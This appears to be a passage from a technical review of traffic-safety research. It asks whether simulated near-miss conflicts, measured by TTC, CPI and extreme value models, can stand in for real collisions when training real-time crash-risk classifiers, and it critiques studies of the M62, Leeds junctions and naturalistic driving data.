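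They checked the conflicts with the Crash Potential Index (CPI), which estimates how much of a vehicle's journey it spends unable to brake hard enough:

CPI = Σ (P × b × Δt) / T

Here P is the probability that the deceleration needed to avoid a crash exceeds what the vehicle can achieve, b is 1 while the vehicle is interacting with another and 0 otherwise, Δt is the time step, and T is the total travel time. The researchers assumed that cars can brake at 8.45 m/s² on average and heavy goods vehicles at 5.01 m/s², both with a standard deviation of 1.4 m/s². If avoiding a crash requires braking at 5.65 m/s², P is about 2.3% for a car and about 68% for a heavy goods vehicle. If the car's required deceleration stays at that level for half a second while it drives the 4.52 km at 100 km/h, its CPI is about 0.00007.

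For most time intervals, the simulated M62 values were similar to those from a simulation of NGSIM, a set of vehicle paths recorded on American roads. They were also close to the values from the recorded paths. Katrakazas and colleagues concluded that the simulated conflicts resembled realistic hazards.

That conclusion is too strong for the purpose. The comparison was with traffic on other roads and involved no collisions, so at best it shows that the average severity was plausible. A classifier also needs the conflicts to occur in the right traffic conditions, and a simulation could match the average CPI while producing conflicts at the wrong times. Collision records for the same section of the M62 would have been a more direct check.

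The simulated drivers are another weakness. They follow the Wiedemann 99 model, a set of rules for keeping a distance from the vehicle in front. The best match to the measured flows came from a standstill distance of 1.5 m, a time gap of 0.9 s and a variation of 4 m, which are also VISSIM's default values. At 100 km/h, a simulated driver therefore follows at about 26 to 31 m. Simulated drivers are never distracted or asleep, so conflicts occur only in situations that the rules handle badly.

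### Moving the threshold

The labels also depend on the TTC threshold. The invented example below shows the lowest TTC in four 30-second periods. It leaves out PET for simplicity.

| What happens | Lowest TTC | Threshold 1.3 s | Threshold 1.5 s | Threshold 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car cuts in sharply | 1.1 s | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| A driver brakes late behind a queue | 1.4 s | Safe | Dangerous | Dangerous |
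| Traffic slows gradually | 2.6 s | Safe | Safe | Dangerous |
| Traffic flows freely | 8 s | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Katrakazas and colleagues used a threshold of 1.3 s for the simulation and 1.5 s for their drive on the M1, while Hussain and colleagues used 3 s with a version of TTC that allows for acceleration. A classifier that labels the late braking dangerous is right at a threshold of 1.5 s but raises a false alarm at 1.3 s. Changing the threshold therefore changes the classifier's recall and false alarm rate even when the traffic and the classifier stay the same.

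No TTC threshold is clearly correct. According to *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), researchers don't agree on what counts as dangerous unless TTC is very low, and many encounters below 1.5 s end safely. The correlation between conflicts and crashes also varies with the threshold, the setting and the study design. The paper concludes that measures like TTC are reliable for ranking severity but not for estimating absolute risk.

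### Extrapolating from conflicts to collisions

Traffic researchers use extreme value theory to estimate how often conflicts become so severe that they are collisions, without simply dividing them into dangerous and safe. Hydrologists use the same theory to estimate the height of a flood larger than any on record.

Hussain and colleagues first divided their recordings into signal cycles, each a full sequence of the traffic lights. They then took the most severe conflict in each cycle and put a minus sign in front of its TTC, so that higher values are worse and zero is a collision. To these values they fitted the generalised extreme value distribution, which gives the probability that the worst conflict in a cycle is no more severe than z:

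G(z) = exp(−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ shows where typical values lie, the scale σ how widely they spread, and the shape ξ how quickly extreme values become rarer. The probability of a collision in one cycle is

R = 1 − G(0)

and multiplying R by the number of cycles in five years gives the expected number of collisions.

Suppose μ is −2 s, σ is 0.5 s and ξ is −0.20. The bracket is then 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, and R is about 0.00032, or 32 collisions in 100,000 cycles. If ξ is −0.22, the estimate falls to 6.5 collisions, and if ξ is −0.25, it falls to zero. A few hundred cycles are hardly enough to distinguish these values of ξ, so the estimate can be very uncertain even when the curve fits the observed conflicts well.

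The researchers let μ vary with the traffic, so each cycle has its own risk. Risk rose with flow, speed and queue size, and fell when more vehicles arrived on green. The next table compares their five-year estimates with the recorded crashes.

| Junction | Estimated crashes | 95% interval of the estimate | Recorded crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appleby–Stafford | 4.7 | 0 to 31.7 | 6 |
| Beaudesert–Granard | 10.35 | 0 to 30.9 | 16 |
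| Logan–Kessels | 6 | 0 to 29.6 | 9 |

Hussain and colleagues call this a close match. Each estimate falls within the statistical range for the recorded crashes, but the ranges cover everything from no crashes to about 30, so the estimates were very unlikely to fall outside them. The estimates also rank the three junctions correctly, which a random order would do one time in six. All three estimates are too low, with a total of 21 crashes against 31 recorded.

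The comparison also doesn't show whether the method identifies the right moments, as a real-time label must. The researchers trained a neural network to forecast the risk 20 to 25 minutes ahead, but they had no crash data for single cycles, so they compared its forecasts with their own extreme value estimates. They recommend comparing the forecasts with crash data in future work.

A second version of the method, called peak over threshold, keeps every conflict beyond a severity cut-off instead of one per cycle. Researchers often choose the cut-off by inspecting graphs, and the choice affects the result. Liu (2025), in *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation*, treated the cut-off as another unknown to estimate. At three junctions in Surrey, British Columbia, this gave better crash estimates than setting the cut-off with graphs or quantile regression.

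### Simulated conflicts and recorded crashes in Leeds

In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) compared crash predictions with police records from 2021 to 2023, a comparison that is missing for the M62. They simulated five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds and used the peak-over-threshold method to predict crashes from the simulated conflicts. For each junction, they ran five one-hour simulations with rule-based drivers, who followed a Wiedemann model with default settings, and another five with a neural network trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries.

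Both kinds of driver reproduced the measured flows, with GEH below 5 at every junction. But the Wiedemann conflicts gave no useful predictions, because the statistical fit was invalid at four junctions and predicted zero crashes at the fifth. A second rule-based model also failed. With the neural network, the average prediction from the five runs fell within the 95% range for recorded crashes at all five junctions. When the researchers pooled the conflicts from all the runs before fitting the distribution, the predictions fell within that range at three junctions.

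This weakens the case for the M62 data, because it shows that a simulation can pass the flow test and still produce unrealistic conflicts. Liu and colleagues note that earlier researchers predicted crashes successfully with the Wiedemann model after calibrating it to vehicle paths from the same junctions, but Katrakazas and colleagues calibrated theirs only to flows and travel times. The M62 conflicts may be more realistic than those in Leeds because a motorway is simpler than an urban junction, but nobody has checked whether they are.

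The neural network's success is less impressive than it sounds, because the five junctions had only 17 recorded crashes in three years and the ranges are therefore wide. A guess of 1.2 crashes a year at every junction would also have fallen within all five ranges. The published formula is also incomplete, because it scales up the risk per extreme conflict to a full year without multiplying by the number of such conflicts. Doubling that number at a junction would not change the prediction.

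The neural network's drivers sometimes crashed, unlike the rule-based ones. Counting those crashes directly gave 47,304 a year at one junction, where the police recorded an average of 2.67. Liu and colleagues attribute this overestimate to the training data, which contained many near misses but hardly any crashes.

### Newer measures tested on real crashes

Other researchers have tested risk measures on naturalistic driving data, collected from instrumented cars that volunteers drive in everyday life. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* trains a neural network on pairs of moments, one of which is known to be more dangerous. A moment just before a crash ranks above an earlier one, a moment from a near-crash ranks above one from normal driving, and a copy of a moment with a shorter gap ranks above the original. Training therefore requires no TTC threshold.

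The training data came from the 100-Car study in the United States and contained 180 crash or near-crash sequences and 129 safe ones. The researchers tested the network on crashes from SHRP2, a much larger study not used for training. The table gives the average specificity when each measure detects 90 to 100% of the dangerous events.

| Measure | 100-Car | SHRP2 crashes |
|---|---|---|
| TTC in two dimensions | 80.1% | 52.0% |
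| Time advantage (predicted time between two vehicles at a crossing point) | 84.0% | 44.2% |
| Emergency index (braking needed to avoid a conflict) | 83.9% | 45.0% |
| Gap compared with normal driving | 82.8% | 76.5% |
| Network trained on pairs | 97.1% | 85.9% |

The first three measures did much worse on SHRP2 than on 100-Car. The 100-Car events include near-crashes, while the SHRP2 test used only crashes, so part of the drop may come from differences between near-crashes and crashes. Differences in equipment, places and drivers could also explain it. The 100-Car figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers excluded safe sequences with braking above 1.5 m/s², which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

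In the same study, training on simulated conflicts alone gave an average specificity of about 20%. Adding simulated conflicts to a small amount of real data raised specificity from 71% to about 84%, but adding them to more real data made almost no difference. These networks assess individual encounters, whereas the M62 classifier uses traffic averages. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a classifier trained only on simulated conflicts would work on a real road.

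The measure in the fourth row comes from *Learning Collision Risk from Naturalistic Driving with Generalised Surrogate Safety Measures* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025). Their program learns how much space drivers normally leave in a given situation and assigns a high risk to unusually short gaps. It needs no crash labels, so it can be trained despite the shortage of collisions. But it may flag unusual driving that is safe and miss dangerous habits that are common, such as tailgating. Jiao and colleagues tested the program on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. Near-crashes far outnumber crashes in such data, so good overall results may hide poor results for crashes.

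*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) proposes replacing TTC with the smallest constant relative acceleration that would prevent a collision. Suppose two vehicles are 2 s from colliding. If their paths overlap by 0.2 m, a sideways acceleration of 0.1 m/s² is enough to avoid contact. If they overlap by 2 m, they need ten times as much, or they must brake. TTC is 2 s in both cases, although the second collision is much harder to avoid. Labels based on this measure would still need a threshold between dangerous and safe.

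Near misses are also useful for training the software that drives the vehicle. University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* reports that training on both near misses and crashes improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90% at a test facility. In simulated tests, near misses were a thousand times more common than crashes. The result is of little help in deciding how to label traffic, because the researchers did not test whether the same traffic precedes both events. It does show that the difference between the two outcomes is informative. A near miss is an example of a successful escape, and that information is lost when a classifier labels both events "dangerous".

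### Whether a good conflict predictor predicts collisions

Adding near misses to a small number of crashes makes a risk estimate more precise, but it can also bias the estimate if the two have different causes. NHTSA used precision and bias as its criteria when it studied whether near-crashes could substitute for crashes.

A classifier that predicts near misses well may still predict collisions badly. Suppose that in one year, congested traffic on a road segment produces 1,000 near misses and one collision, while fast traffic at night produces 20 near misses and one collision. A classifier that labels only the congested traffic dangerous would warn of 98% of the near misses but only one of the two collisions.

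Orsini, Gecchele and colleagues (2021), in *Real-time conflict prediction*, used radar on a real motorway, which avoids the problem of simulated drivers. They trained five types of classifier to predict rear-end conflicts from traffic conditions, and all five performed better than most published crash-based models. They explain that traffic may be more closely linked to conflicts than to crashes, since some crashes have causes unrelated to traffic, such as distraction. If so, the better scores partly reflect an easier task. The same radar stations also supplied the TTC values and the traffic measurements, and closely spaced vehicles at uneven speeds will have low TTCs almost by definition.

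No classifier using traffic averages could predict a distracted driver's crash in smooth traffic, so training on conflicts loses nothing there. This reasoning does not apply to the night-time collision in the example if fast traffic was part of the cause. Giving more weight to severe conflicts, as extreme value theory does, may help, because a brief close approach in a slow queue would then count for less.

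Researchers can also choose the measure to suit the manoeuvre. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), a review of near-miss measures, treats their validity as specific to each scenario and describes how to combine suitable measures into one risk estimate. For example, TTC suits a car closing on the one in front, while PET suits vehicles whose paths cross. A classifier trained on one type of conflict should be tested on the same type of collision. Hussain and colleagues did this by comparing rear-end conflicts with rear-end crashes, but the Leeds records did not give the crash type.

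Evidence from real roads also links near misses to crashes. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026) supports using hard braking recorded by vehicles to indicate the crash risk of road segments. But such evidence compares places, and a place with more traffic may have more near misses and crashes. A real-time label has to distinguish dangerous minutes from safe ones at the same place.

The most convincing reply would be to train a classifier on conflicts and test it on collisions. Testing needs far fewer collisions than training. With 100 collisions, a measured recall of 70% would be accurate to within about nine percentage points. Katrakazas and colleagues tested their M62 classifier only on simulated conflicts, and they used collisions to both train and test their Athens classifier. Applying the M62 classifier unchanged to the traffic before recorded collisions on the same 4.52 km stretch, and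 to ordinary traffic for comparison, would show whether its labels are accurate outside the simulation.
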